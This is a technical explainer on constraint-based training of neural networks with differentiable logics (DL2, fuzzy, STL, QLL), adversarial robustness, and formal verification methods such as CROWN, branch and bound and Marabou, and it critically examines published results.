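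Training with DL2 raised constraint security on this formula from 63.6% to 88.6% at ε = 16/255, while clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.3%. The higher constraint security means that the network more often commits to one group under attack, but it doesn't measure how often that group is correct.

Leaving out the label also lets the network learn from unlabelled images. Fischer and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with 20 groups of related classes, using labels for 20% of the training images and only the constraint for another 60%. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%, and the share of test images that satisfied the constraint rose from 74.8% to 90.9%.

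### Training on the violations a search finds

A formula about every point in a region needs a search, just as adversarial training does. The DL2 algorithm works as follows:

1. Separate the formula into an input region, such as "z is within ε of x", and a condition on the network's outputs at z.
2. Draw a batch of training examples.
3. For each example x, run PGD inside the region to find a point z where the condition fails.
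4. Add the prediction loss at x to the constraint loss at z, with a weight on each.
5. Update the network's weights while holding z fixed, and repeat with the next batch.

One could also leave the region in the formula and translate everything. A search for a violation of "if ‖x − z‖∞ ≤ ε, then the logit is above δ" would then have to minimise

max(‖x − z‖∞ − ε, 0) + max(logit − δ, 0)

The two terms can differ greatly in size, and the search tends to reduce mainly the larger one. Projecting z back into the region after each step keeps the first term at zero. This works for any convex region with a fast projection, including L∞, L2 and L1 balls.

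The prediction loss stops the network from satisfying the constraint in a useless way, for example by returning the same output for every input. Balancing it against the constraint loss by hand takes many trial runs, so Flinkow and colleagues used GradNorm, which adjusts the weight on each loss during training to keep both improving at similar rates.

For the search in step 3, Fischer and colleagues minimise the loss of the negated condition. With logits of 2.0 for the true class and 1.5 and 1.0 for the others, the negation is "some other class scores higher", and its loss is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. PGD can follow the gradient of this loss towards a violation. Once it finds one, the loss is zero and the search stops, even if much worse violations are nearby.

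Flinkow and colleagues define the search as maximising the loss of the condition, to find the worst violation. However, a DL2 loss is zero wherever the condition holds. It is flat at logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, so PGD has no direction to follow unless a random start already violates the condition. They used up to 70 random restarts, which makes this problem less likely to matter, but a test based on this loss can still overstate constraint security.

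### Adversarial training as a special case

Take the condition log pₜ ≥ 0, where pₜ is the probability of the true class. It requires a probability of 1, since logarithms of smaller probabilities are negative. Its DL2 loss is

max(0 − log pₜ, 0) = −log pₜ

which is exactly the cross-entropy. If the search maximises this loss over the perturbation set, and the prediction loss on clean images has a weight of zero, the algorithm is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so every point violates the condition and the flat regions described above don't arise.

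Requiring pₜ ≥ 0.52 instead gives a loss that becomes zero once the true class's probability reaches 52%. Standard robustness with δ = 0 gives the loss ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, which penalises any change in the output, much like the second term of TRADES.

### DL2's robustness results and the 0.52 threshold

Fischer and colleagues tested several constraints on networks trained with labels. For robustness, they used strong classification robustness, which sets a threshold for the true class. The table compares ordinary training with DL2, in percent. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

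| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.56 → 99.60 | 0.00 → 99.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.56 → 92.93 | 0.00 → 99.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 0.00 → 99.95 |

The appendix gives ε = 0.3 for all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, that is more than nine times the usual 8/255, at which networks reached only about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2025. The result would therefore be astonishing if it measured classification robustness.

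The CIFAR-10 figures alone also rule out that interpretation. The network misclassified 7.82% of the clean test images, but the attack found violations on only 0.05%. So at least 7.77% of the images passed the robustness test even though the network misclassified them before any attack.

The explanation is probably the threshold, which the appendix gives as 0.52. The constraint's definition compares the threshold with the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so no network could satisfy the constraint. Casadio and colleagues and Flinkow and colleagues both took 0.52 to be a probability. Under that reading, a misclassified image could not satisfy the constraint, because a class with a probability above 0.52 is always the one predicted. Yet constraint security is higher than clean accuracy on all three datasets.

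The threshold was almost certainly on a logit instead. When Fischer and colleagues explain their algorithm, they write the same rule with a logit in place of the log-probability, and this version fits the results. The only other explanation is that the attack missed failures on the unaltered images, which would make the results even less reliable.

A network could pass a logit threshold by adding 100 to every logit, so the threshold does not keep the label from changing. The 99.95% result therefore shows that DL2 can train a network to satisfy the formula it is given, at least against 7-step PGD, but gives almost no evidence about whether the label stays correct.

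The Lipschitz results have a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, constraint security rose from 0% to 99.55% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the constraint limits how fast the logits change, and multiplying them all by 0.01 makes them change 100 times more slowly without affecting any prediction.

A constraint on similar classes gives better evidence. It requires pictures of cars to score higher as trucks than as dogs, with four similar rules for deer, planes, dogs and cats. Constraint security rose from 50.5% to 99.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.0%. The rules cover only five of the ten equally common classes, so half of the test images pass automatically. On the other half, the share without a violation rose from about 1% to 99%. Adding a constant to every logit can't achieve this, because the rules compare logits with each other.

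A constraint requiring the output to change evenly along the line between two images was harder to learn, and DL2 raised its constraint security on MNIST only from 17.6% to 42.2%.

The search also slows training. Fischer and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly a factor of 10, which is accurate for the robustness constraint on CIFAR-10, where one pass through the data took 419 seconds instead of 41. On MNIST, with 50 PGD steps, a pass took 866 seconds instead of 14, about 61 times as long.

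### Boxes and rules that apply everywhere

A single radius ε makes sense for pixels, which all have the same scale, but less so for a controller whose inputs include an angle that varies by 0.9 radians and a position that varies by 41 metres. With ε = 0.1, the angle could move by a ninth of its range and the position by only about a four-hundredth.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* therefore replaces the ball with a box that has its own lower and upper limits for each input:

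lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every input i

The usual L∞ perturbation set is the box with limits xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Adapting PGD to a different box only requires changing the limits in its projection step.

A rule's premise can also define a box, without reference to a training example. The premise of the ACAS Xu rule sets lower limits on the distance and the aircraft's own speed, and an upper limit on the intruder's speed. (The paper lists the intruder's limit, 60 feet per second, as a lower limit, which would make the rule about faster intruders.) Inputs that the rule doesn't mention keep their full range.

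For a rule of this kind, the share of test inputs for which an attack finds no violation has little meaning, because every input shares the same region. A single violation anywhere in the box means the rule fails.

The framework also allows premises that combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Combining two overlapping boxes with "and" gives another box, but combining two separate boxes with "or" does not, and neither does negating a box. The search then has to cover several boxes one by one.

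Its first experiment trains networks on MNIST for standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Training with DL2 raised constraint security from 0.5% to 92.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 97.0%. Both DL2 figures come from whichever of the last ten epochs did best on the test set, so they slightly overstate DL2's performance.

### A gliding drone

The training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so the second experiment uses a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) designed the task in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should follow the line y = −x downwards. The network learned to imitate a conventional, hand-tuned controller, which made 24 decisions on each of nine simulated flights. The network receives the drone's velocity,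 position, pitch angle and pitch rate, and returns a number between 0.181 and 0.193 that sets the centre of mass.

The network here predicts a number instead of a class, so the rules restrict that number. The framework's experiment trained a separate network for each rule. The table shows the change from ordinary training to DL2, with root-mean-square error as a percentage of the output range.

| Rule | Constraint security (%) | Error (%) |
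|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down (output at least 0.187) | 34.4 → 98.4 | 3.0 → 5.5 |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle: output between 0.184 and 0.190 | 0.0 → 95.3 | 3.0 → 8.6 |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up (output at most 0.187) | 0.0 → 95.3 | 3.0 → 10.2 |
| Close to the line: Lipschitz robustness with L = 0.3 | 0.0 → 71.9 | 3.0 → 15.4 |

The gains are large, but the networks copy the original controller less accurately. For the Lipschitz rule, the error is five times as high. The test set also seems to be tiny, because all the percentages are multiples of 1/64, so 98.4% probably means 63 states out of 64.

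The result for the third rule is hard to interpret. As printed, the rule applies only when the forward speed is at most −0.3 metres per second, its definition of "moving fast", but the listed speeds run from 0.97 to 3.49. The rule therefore never applies and can't be violated, so the ordinary network should have scored 100%, but it scored 0%. The experiment must have used some other condition.

The boxes also fit the task poorly. Whether the drone is close to the line depends on x and y together, but a box limits each separately. The framework takes x from a recorded state and limits y to within 2 metres of the line at that x, but its conditions, as printed, do not limit x. Around a state with x = 10, the box for "close to the line" runs from y = −12 to y = −8, so it includes the point (40, −10), which is 30 metres above the line.

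Kessler and colleagues wrote their original rules as relations between inputs, which describe the region exactly. PGD could handle a single relation because the projection is easy. For example, a relation might require x + y to be at least 0. The point (3, −3.6) violates this constraint by 0.6, and adding 0.3 to each coordinate gives the nearest allowed point, (3.3, −3.3). Combining such relations with box limits takes more computation, but the DL2 algorithm requires only a convex region with a practical projection.

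### What a loss of zero proves

A constraint loss of zero at z guarantees that the condition holds at z, but it may fail at a point right next to it. In the drone experiment, PGD took 50 steps from each of 80 random starts, so a state could pass after the search had checked about 4,000 points in a six-dimensional box.

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel note in *SaDe* that training with a penalty for broken constraints reduces violations on the training set but doesn't guarantee that the model always satisfies the constraints.

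## How the choice of logic changes training

A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning a formula into a loss, and DL2 is one example. Other differentiable logics give the same formula different loss values and gradients, so training updates the network's weights differently. The choice of logic affects how quickly the network learns to satisfy the formula and whether it does so in the way the engineer intended.

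### Fuzzy logics

Logicians developed fuzzy logics for vague statements, such as "this man is tall", long before anyone used them to train networks. Every formula gets a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the training loss is 1 minus that value. In the table, a and b are the truth values of A and B.

| Logic | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
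| Product | ab | a + b − ab |

Suppose A has truth value a = 0.6 and B has truth value b = 0.3. In Gödel logic "A and B" is 0.3, and only an increase in b raises it. In Łukasiewicz logic the value is 0 and stays there after a small change to either part, so training gets no gradient. In product logic the value is 0.18, with a gradient of 0.3 for a and 0.6 for b. Increasing either part therefore raises the value, but the gradients are small when both parts are low. If a and b are both 0.1, each gradient is only 0.1. The Yager family of logics has a parameter that moves it from Łukasiewicz towards Gödel logic.

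Fuzzy logics usually have no rule for comparing two numbers. In their 2024 comparison of logics, Flinkow and colleagues gave x ≤ y the truth value 1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y|), which falls as the violation grows relative to the size of the numbers. 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 therefore get the same truth value, whereas DL2's penalty is 1,000 times as large for the second.

### STL and QLL

DL2 and the fuzzy rule above treat all satisfied comparisons alike, however narrowly they hold. Two newer logics preserve the margin by translating x ≤ y into the violation v = x − y, which is positive when the comparison fails and negative when x < y.

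Quantitative Linear Logic, or QLL, combines two violations v and w as follows:

- v and w: (1/p) · log(e^(pv) + e^(pw))
- v or w: −(1/p) · log(e^(−pv) + e^(−pw))

The parameter p sets the hardness. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger violation and "or" the smaller one.

The other logic comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a language for describing behaviour over time, such as "visit both regions every four seconds". Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, designed its "and" to help robots learn such tasks. With the signs reversed so that lower is better, let m be the largest violation and dᵢ = (vᵢ − m)/m. The value of the conjunction is

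- m · Σᵢ e^((1+ν)dᵢ) / Σᵢ e^(νdᵢ) if m is positive;
- Σᵢ vᵢ e^(−νdᵢ) / Σᵢ e^(−νdᵢ) if m is negative;
- 0 if m is 0.

A larger ν again brings the result closer to the largest violation. To compute "or", one reverses the sign of every violation, applies "and", and reverses the sign of the result.

The earlier DL2 example also shows how the logics differ. Its logits are 2.0 for the true class and 2.5 and 1.0 for the others, so the violations are 0.5 and −1.0. The table gives the value of "and" under each logic for this case and two others, with the gradient for each part in brackets.

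| Violations | DL2 | STL (ν = 1) | QLL (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −1.0 | 0.5 (1, 0) | 0.48 (0.87, −0.04) | 0.70 (0.82, 0.18) |
| −0.5 and −1.0 | 0 (0, 0) | −0.63 (1.12, 0.07) | −0.03 (0.62, 0.38) |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 0 (0, 0) | −0.50 (0.50, 0.50) | 0.19 (0.50, 0.50) |

In the first row, DL2's gradient affects only the violated comparison, while 18% of QLL's gradient goes to widening the margin of the comparison that already holds. In the second row, the formula is true, so DL2's gradient is zero. QLL's gradients still add up to 1, and an attack can follow them towards a violation.

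The third row shows a drawback of QLL, whose value is +0.19 even though both comparisons hold. A positive value would normally mean that the formula is false. Under the soundness theorem of Flinkow and colleagues, a value is zero or less exactly when the formula is true, but this applies only in the limit of infinite p. At finite p, "and" adds up to log(n)/p to the largest of n violations. This error is safe, because a conjunction of comparisons with a value of zero or less is still true. However, "or" can make a false formula appear true. At p = 1, for example, two violations of 0.5 give −0.19, although both comparisons fail.

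#### QLL and cross-entropy

For classification robustness, QLL leads back to something familiar. Flinkow and colleagues write this property as a comparison of the true class with every class, including itself. The comparison with itself has a violation of 0 and adds e⁰ = 1 inside the logarithm. At p = 1, with logits zᵢ and true class t, the loss is

log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ − zₜ)

which is exactly the cross-entropy. Training on it at the point an attack finds is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, plus a prediction loss on the clean image. At p = 5, which Flinkow and colleagues used for this property, the loss is the cross-entropy of logits multiplied by 5, divided by 5. Their baseline was a network trained only on clean images, so their results do not show whether QLL improves on ordinary adversarial training here.

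### Why no "and" has every useful property

Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted a robot to get credit for partial progress. If "and" is a minimum, improving one part of a conjunction changes nothing unless that part was the worst. They called this shadowing, and they called the property that improving any part improves the whole shadow-lifting. Their formal definition requires only that the derivative with respect to each part be positive at points where all the parts are equal and nonzero.

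They also wanted "and" to be idempotent, meaning that "A and A" equals A. In ordinary logic, "and" is idempotent and also associative, so the placement of brackets doesn't matter. No differentiable operation can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. Suppose three conditions score 1, 1 and 1.1, where higher is better. If the operation is associative and idempotent, the two 1s merge and the result is "1 and 1.1". If the second score rises to 1.1, the two 1.1s merge instead and the result is still "1 and 1.1", so the improvement has no effect. The same holds if 1.1 is replaced throughout by any score above 1, however close to 1. The derivative with respect to the second score must therefore be zero where all three scores are 1, so the operation is not shadow-lifting.

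The contradiction arises only when "and" must be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting. The 2024 paper by Flinkow and colleagues leaves out idempotence and reports that no "and" can be both associative and shadow-lifting, but DL2 uses addition for "and", which is both.

Each logic therefore gives something up:

- Gödel logic gives up shadow-lifting.
- DL2, product logic and QLL give up idempotence. In DL2, writing a condition twice doubles its weight in training.
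- STL gives up associativity. Where all violations are equal, "(A and B) and C" gives C half of the gradient, while "A and (B and C)" gives half to A. STL avoids this by combining the whole list at once, which gives each part a third.
- Łukasiewicz logic is associative but lacks the other two.

Shadow-lifting is also a fairly weak property, because its definition covers only equal parts. The −0.04 in the table means that STL's loss falls slightly when the satisfied comparison gets worse. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that any "and" with all the properties they wanted must sometimes behave this way. QLL's derivatives are positive at all finite values.

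In Varnai and Dimarogonas's robot simulation, their version of "and" led to successful plans 20–25% faster than the minimum. But when the robot had no initial guidance, it found a feasible plan in only 60% of 25 runs, compared with 84% with the minimum.

### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

An "if–then" rule is vacuously true whenever its premise is false. A network can therefore satisfy "if the picture shows a cat, dog must score at least as high as frog" by never predicting cat.

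Flinkow and colleagues saw this happen on CIFAR-10 with ten rules, one for each class. For example, if cat has a probability of at least 10%, dog must be at least as probable as frog. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot all be below 10%. A network therefore can't avoid every rule, but it can avoid nine by keeping the probabilities of nine classes below 10%. If it answered "cat" for every picture, with dog a distant second, it would satisfy all ten rules and classify 10% of the images correctly.

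Training with most of the fuzzy logics produced networks not much better than that. Fuzzy logics have several versions of "if A then B", and their definitions may explain why some did worse than others. Suppose the network gives a picture 5% cat, 9% frog and 1% dog. The premise, "cat is at least 10%", is false, so the rule holds. But under the fuzzy comparison, the premise still has a truth value of 0.67, and the conclusion, "dog is at least as probable as frog", has a value of 0.2. The loss is therefore above zero, and training can reduce it by making the premise less true or the conclusion more true. The table shows the gradient for each version at these probabilities, along with accuracy and security after training, in percent.

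| If A then B | Formula | Premise | Conclusion | Clean accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | b (1 if a < b) | 0 | 1 | 58.9 | 86.1 |
| Goguen | b/a (1 if a ≤ b) | −0.45 | 1.5 | 52.5 | 79.7 |
| Yager | b^a | −0.55 | 1.14 | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + b, 1) | −1 | 1 | 18.7 | 97.1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | −0.8 | 0.67 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − a, b) | −1 | 0 | 13.9 | 21.8 |

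Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 62.8% and a constraint security of 37.0%. Clean accuracy collapsed under the four versions that push the network hardest to change the premise rather than the conclusion. This pattern fits the explanation of Flinkow and colleagues, who found that networks lowered the score of the class in the premise even when it was the correct one, though one example point can't prove the cause. DL2 raised clean accuracy to 65.5% and constraint security to 61.7%. Its loss is exactly zero for the picture above because it multiplies the loss of the conclusion by the loss of "cat is below 10%", which is zero.

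This is the opposite of what theory predicted. Flinkow and colleagues had singled out the Reichenbach version because it supports both standard patterns of reasoning. It raises the conclusion when the premise is true and lowers the premise when the conclusion is false, but the second pattern also lets a network avoid the rule.

Vacuous satisfaction can also leave clean accuracy unchanged. In one experiment on MNIST, the first of two rules applies when the even digits have a total probability of at least 60%. It then requires the even digits other than the true one to have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. The second rule swaps even and odd. About half of the images show even digits, so each rule should be vacuous about half the time. With four of the fuzzy logics, the first rule was never vacuous and the second always was, so the networks gave the even digits at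 least 60% on every image. (Flinkow and colleagues mistakenly describe the odd digits as always above the threshold.) A network can satisfy both rules on an image of a 7 by giving 25% to the 7 and 15% to each of the five even digits, and it still predicts 7. Clean accuracy stayed at about 91%, and constraint security rose from 25% to over 99%, although the networks had not learned the intended distinction between even and odd.

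### Which logic does best under attack?

The traffic-sign formula from the previous section requires each group of signs to have a very high or very low total probability. It contains "and" and "or" but no "if". On GTSRB, every fuzzy logic had higher constraint security than DL2, which reached 88.6%. Product logic reached 92.8%, Yager 93.1%, Gödel 93.6% and Łukasiewicz 94.2%, and clean accuracy stayed above 98%. The two logics with a shadow-lifting "and", DL2 and product, had the lowest constraint security.

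The fuzzy rule also beat DL2 on standard robustness, which needs only a comparison. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, its constraint security was 93.5%, against 80.8% for DL2, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 91.0% against 93.0%. On Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.2, constraint security was 86.9% for the fuzzy rule and 58.1% for DL2. Flinkow and colleagues concluded that strong gradients mattered more than shadow-lifting, valid patterns of reasoning or the preservation of logical truths, and that the best logic depends on the task.

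Their rankings have a serious weakness, however, because the attack on each network used the loss of the logic that had trained it. If that logic has flat regions, the attack is weak and the network looks secure. In the 2026 work on QLL, Flinkow and colleagues measured this effect by also attacking every network with the QLL loss. One task uses photographs that each show three faces of a die. Opposite faces can't both be visible, so the formula requires the network to report exactly one face from each opposite pair. The table gives constraint security in percent.

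| Training | Attack with the training logic's loss | Attack with the QLL loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 25.6 |
| DL2 | 90.0 | 34.1 |
| Gödel | 85.8 | 24.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.2 | 27.0 |
| Product | 92.2 | 30.9 |
| Yager | 91.2 | 34.3 |
| STL (ν = 5) | 41.8 | 44.7 |
| QLL (p = 5) | 51.5 | 49.7 |

Under their own attacks, the DL2 and fuzzy networks seem far more secure than the others, but the QLL attack finds violations on about two thirds or more of their images, which almost reverses the ranking. The last column somewhat favours QLL, because its networks trained against that attack. But every violation the attack finds is real, whichever loss led to it, so the high scores in the middle column are certainly wrong. The differences within the last column are less reliable, because there were only 68 test images and results varied between runs by about 7 to 16 points.

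Flinkow and colleagues now take a more favourable view of shadow-lifting. They write that the fuzzy logics consistently did worse than the shadow-lifting ones, as Varnai and Dimarogonas would have predicted. But product logic is also shadow-lifting, and on the dice it did no better than the other fuzzy logics. They acknowledge that the logics' different ranges could explain the results instead, since STL and QLL use the whole number line, while DL2 and the fuzzy logics stop at a value that means "true".

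One experiment separates the two explanations. Strong classification robustness requires a single logit to exceed a threshold, so its formula has no "and" or "or", and shadow-lifting can't affect the result. STL and QLL translate the formula as the threshold minus the logit, while DL2 replaces negative results with zero. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the QLL attack found no violations in the STL and QLL networks, but the DL2 networks scored only 62.7%. Keeping a gradient after a condition holds therefore makes a large difference by itself. This supports the 2024 conclusion about gradients, even though the attacks behind it were unreliable. When a verifier checked the networks, those trained with QLL did at least as well as the others on most formulas.

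### What the mathematics of these logics proves

In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to compare six differentiable logics: Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager, product, DL2 and STL. None had every property on their list. Product logic and DL2 came closest to combining the usual algebraic laws with shadow-lifting and a sound proof system.

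The work also exposed mistakes in earlier proofs done by hand. The published proof that STL is shadow-lifting left out some cases and a step that needs L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding the limit of a ratio when both terms go to zero. Some fuzzy comparisons in the team's own earlier work gave values outside the intended range of 0 to 1.

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that DL2's theorem linking loss to truth covers only a loss of exactly zero, which they write never occurs in practice, and doesn't explain why a lower loss should be better. The first objection goes too far, since DL2's loss is exactly zero at any point where every comparison holds, although the average over a dataset rarely is. The second objection is fair. In QLL, formulas can be provable to a degree, and they prove that this degree equals e^(−loss), so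 a lower loss always means a more provable formula.

Their theorem covers only formulas without "for every", so it does not cover robustness, which is a statement about every x′ in a perturbation set. Flinkow and colleagues likewise say that a limitation of QLL is the lack of a proven link between the loss on test data and whether the original formula is satisfied.

### Output layers that enforce a rule

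Some rules don't need a search, because the network's last layer can enforce them. For the dice, this layer could compare the scores of the two faces in each opposite pair and report only the higher-scoring face. The network would then report exactly one face from each pair for every image, attacked or not, without training on the formula or using a verifier. Under attack, the network trained with the best logic in the table did this on only about half of the images.

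Flinkow and colleagues list several general versions of this idea. CCN+ and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer build logical constraints into a layer of the network. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer and the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer extend the approach to constraints whose allowed outputs form a non-convex region, such as two separate intervals. A loss, by contrast, affects only training. The finished network can't use the formula to check its own predictions, as the 2024 comparison notes.

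The guarantee covers only the rule. An attack could still change the dice network's prediction from 2 to 5, the opposite face, and the output would be wrong but physically possible. A layer that enforces "if cat, then dog above frog" would also allow an attack to change the prediction from cat to truck, since the rule applies only when the prediction is cat.

Robustness itself is hard to enforce in this way. A layer can apply the ACAS Xu rule about distant, slow aircraft because the network's inputs show whether the rule applies. But classification robustness depends on the true class of the original image x, and the layer receives only the altered image x′, which doesn't identify x or its correct label.

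## How a verifier proves that a network is robust

A verifier checks a finished network by searching for a counterexample, an input in the perturbation set whose output breaks the required condition. For classification robustness, a counterexample is any x′ that gives another class a higher logit than the true class t. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write this as the search for the smallest lead of the true class:

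min over x′ and i ≠ t of [ f(x′)ₜ − f(x′)ᵢ ]

If the smallest lead is at least zero, the network is robust at x. An attack such as PGD can miss the smallest lead, so a proof needs a sound lower bound, a number that the lead can't fall below.

### Why verification is hard

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network linear, so a standard method called linear programming quickly finds the smallest lead. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states.

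The problem is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is quick to check. Given a list of ReLU states, one linear program decides whether a counterexample with those states exists. NP-completeness also means that a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for a large class of hard problems, including 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all the clauses in a list, where clauses have forms such as "A or not B or C".

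*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. One way to do this is to give each variable an input between 0 and 1 and each clause a hidden unit. For the clause above, the unit computes ReLU(b − a − c). When the inputs are 0 or 1, it returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units' values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

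The second output rules out values between 0 and 1. For each variable it adds ReLU(a) − 2 · ReLU(a − 0.5), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of 1 and a second output of 0. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network would solve every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, and nobody knows a method that does that. Many individual networks are still easy to verify.

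### Interval bounds

The cheapest sound bounds come from passing a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. Take the small network

f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that f is always positive. It is, because f equals 1.5 + x when x is negative and 1.5 otherwise, so its minimum is 0.5.

Interval bounds don't show this. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does ReLU(x + 1), while ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on f combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second:

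0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5

This bound is correct but too loose to prove robustness. The first unit is 0 only at x = −1, and the second is 1 only at x = 1, so no single input produces −0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, even though both depend on the same x. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this the dependency problem. In a deep network, the overestimates build up from layer to layer unless training has kept them small.

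### Linear bounds

Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly keep track of the input by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so the first unit is exactly x + 1. The second is at most (x + 1)/2. Hence

f(x) ≥ 0.5 + (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = 1 + x/2

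which is at least 0.5 on the whole range. The linear bound proves the property immediately and even finds the true minimum.

The upper bound on f, 1.5 + (1 − α)x, depends on α. With α = 0 it reaches 2.5, but with α = 1 it is 1.5, the true maximum. Some verifiers therefore adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

Even the best slopes don't always give a bound tight enough for a proof. For 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), the true minimum is 0.1, but the best lower bound that any choice of slopes gives is −0.15.

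### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller ones:

1. Compute a lower bound on the lead. If it is at least zero, this part is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample, for instance with PGD. If one turns up, stop.
3. Otherwise, split this part in two and repeat the process on each half.

Splitting the first example at x = 0 lets interval bounds prove that f is positive. On the left half, ReLU(x) is zero and ReLU(x + 1) is at least 0, so f is at least 0.5. On the right half, ReLU(x + 1) is at least 1 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so f is also at least 0.5. The same split proves that the second example is positive.

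Splitting the inputs works well when a network has only a few of them. An image has too many pixels, so verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead, assuming that a chosen unit is on in one part and off in the other. Units that the bounds already show to be always on or always off need no split, which is why tighter bounds save so much time. In the worst case the verifier has to fix every ReLU as on or off, and then linear programming decides each part. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

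### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier can give three answers: "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". "Proved" means that no counterexample exists. Competition reports call this "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, because the search for a counterexample has no solution. "Refuted" ("sat") means that the verifier has found a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means that the verifier has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample.

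A verifier can return "undecided" whether or not the network is robust. A complete verifier may run out of time, and one that uses bounds without splitting may stop because its bounds are too loose. In one test that Ladner and colleagues report, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images on a CIFAR-10 network. It proved robustness for 60.3% of the images (the certified accuracy) and left 14.3% undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

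### Marabou and α,β-CROWN

Marabou treats a network as a set of linear equations plus one condition for each ReLU. It searches for values that satisfy the linear part, then tries to reduce the total violation of the ReLU conditions to zero (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). If it succeeds, the values describe a counterexample. If not, it splits on the ReLU that most affects the total violation and recomputes the linear bounds.

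Marabou can also produce a certificate that lets a separate program check its proof. This is useful because running the network can confirm a counterexample but not a proof. For each part of the search, the certificate gives a linear equation that follows from the network but no values within the bounds can satisfy. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and was the best verifier that ran without a graphics processor. It did not enter in 2026.

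α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, runs linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors, so it can handle many parts at once. The α refers to the adjustable slopes. The β refers to extra multipliers that bring the assumptions from each split, such as "this unit is off", into the bounds. For smaller networks it can also hand the problem to a general-purpose optimiser.

### One specification for training and proof

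An engineer who writes a training loss and a verification query separately may train for one property and verify another. Vehicle is a language for writing the property once. It translates that specification into a training loss, queries for Marabou, and code for an interactive theorem prover (a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step).

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use it for a car that a neural network steers through a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position, x₀ and x₁, measured from the middle of the road. Whenever both are between −3.25 and 3.25, its output c must satisfy

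|c + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

The ideal output is thus x₁ − 2x₀. This equals −x₀ − (x₀ − x₁), which cancels the car's distance from the middle and its latest movement.

Marabou checks this condition for every pair of readings in the box, without simulating the car. Daggitt and colleagues then prove in the theorem prover that any controller satisfying the condition keeps the car on the road forever, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Because the proof covers any such controller, the theorem prover doesn't have to analyse the network itself.

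### What verifiers could do in 2026

The 2026 competition compared 13 verifiers on 3,618 queries. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 ACAS Xu networks | 13,000 | safety rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
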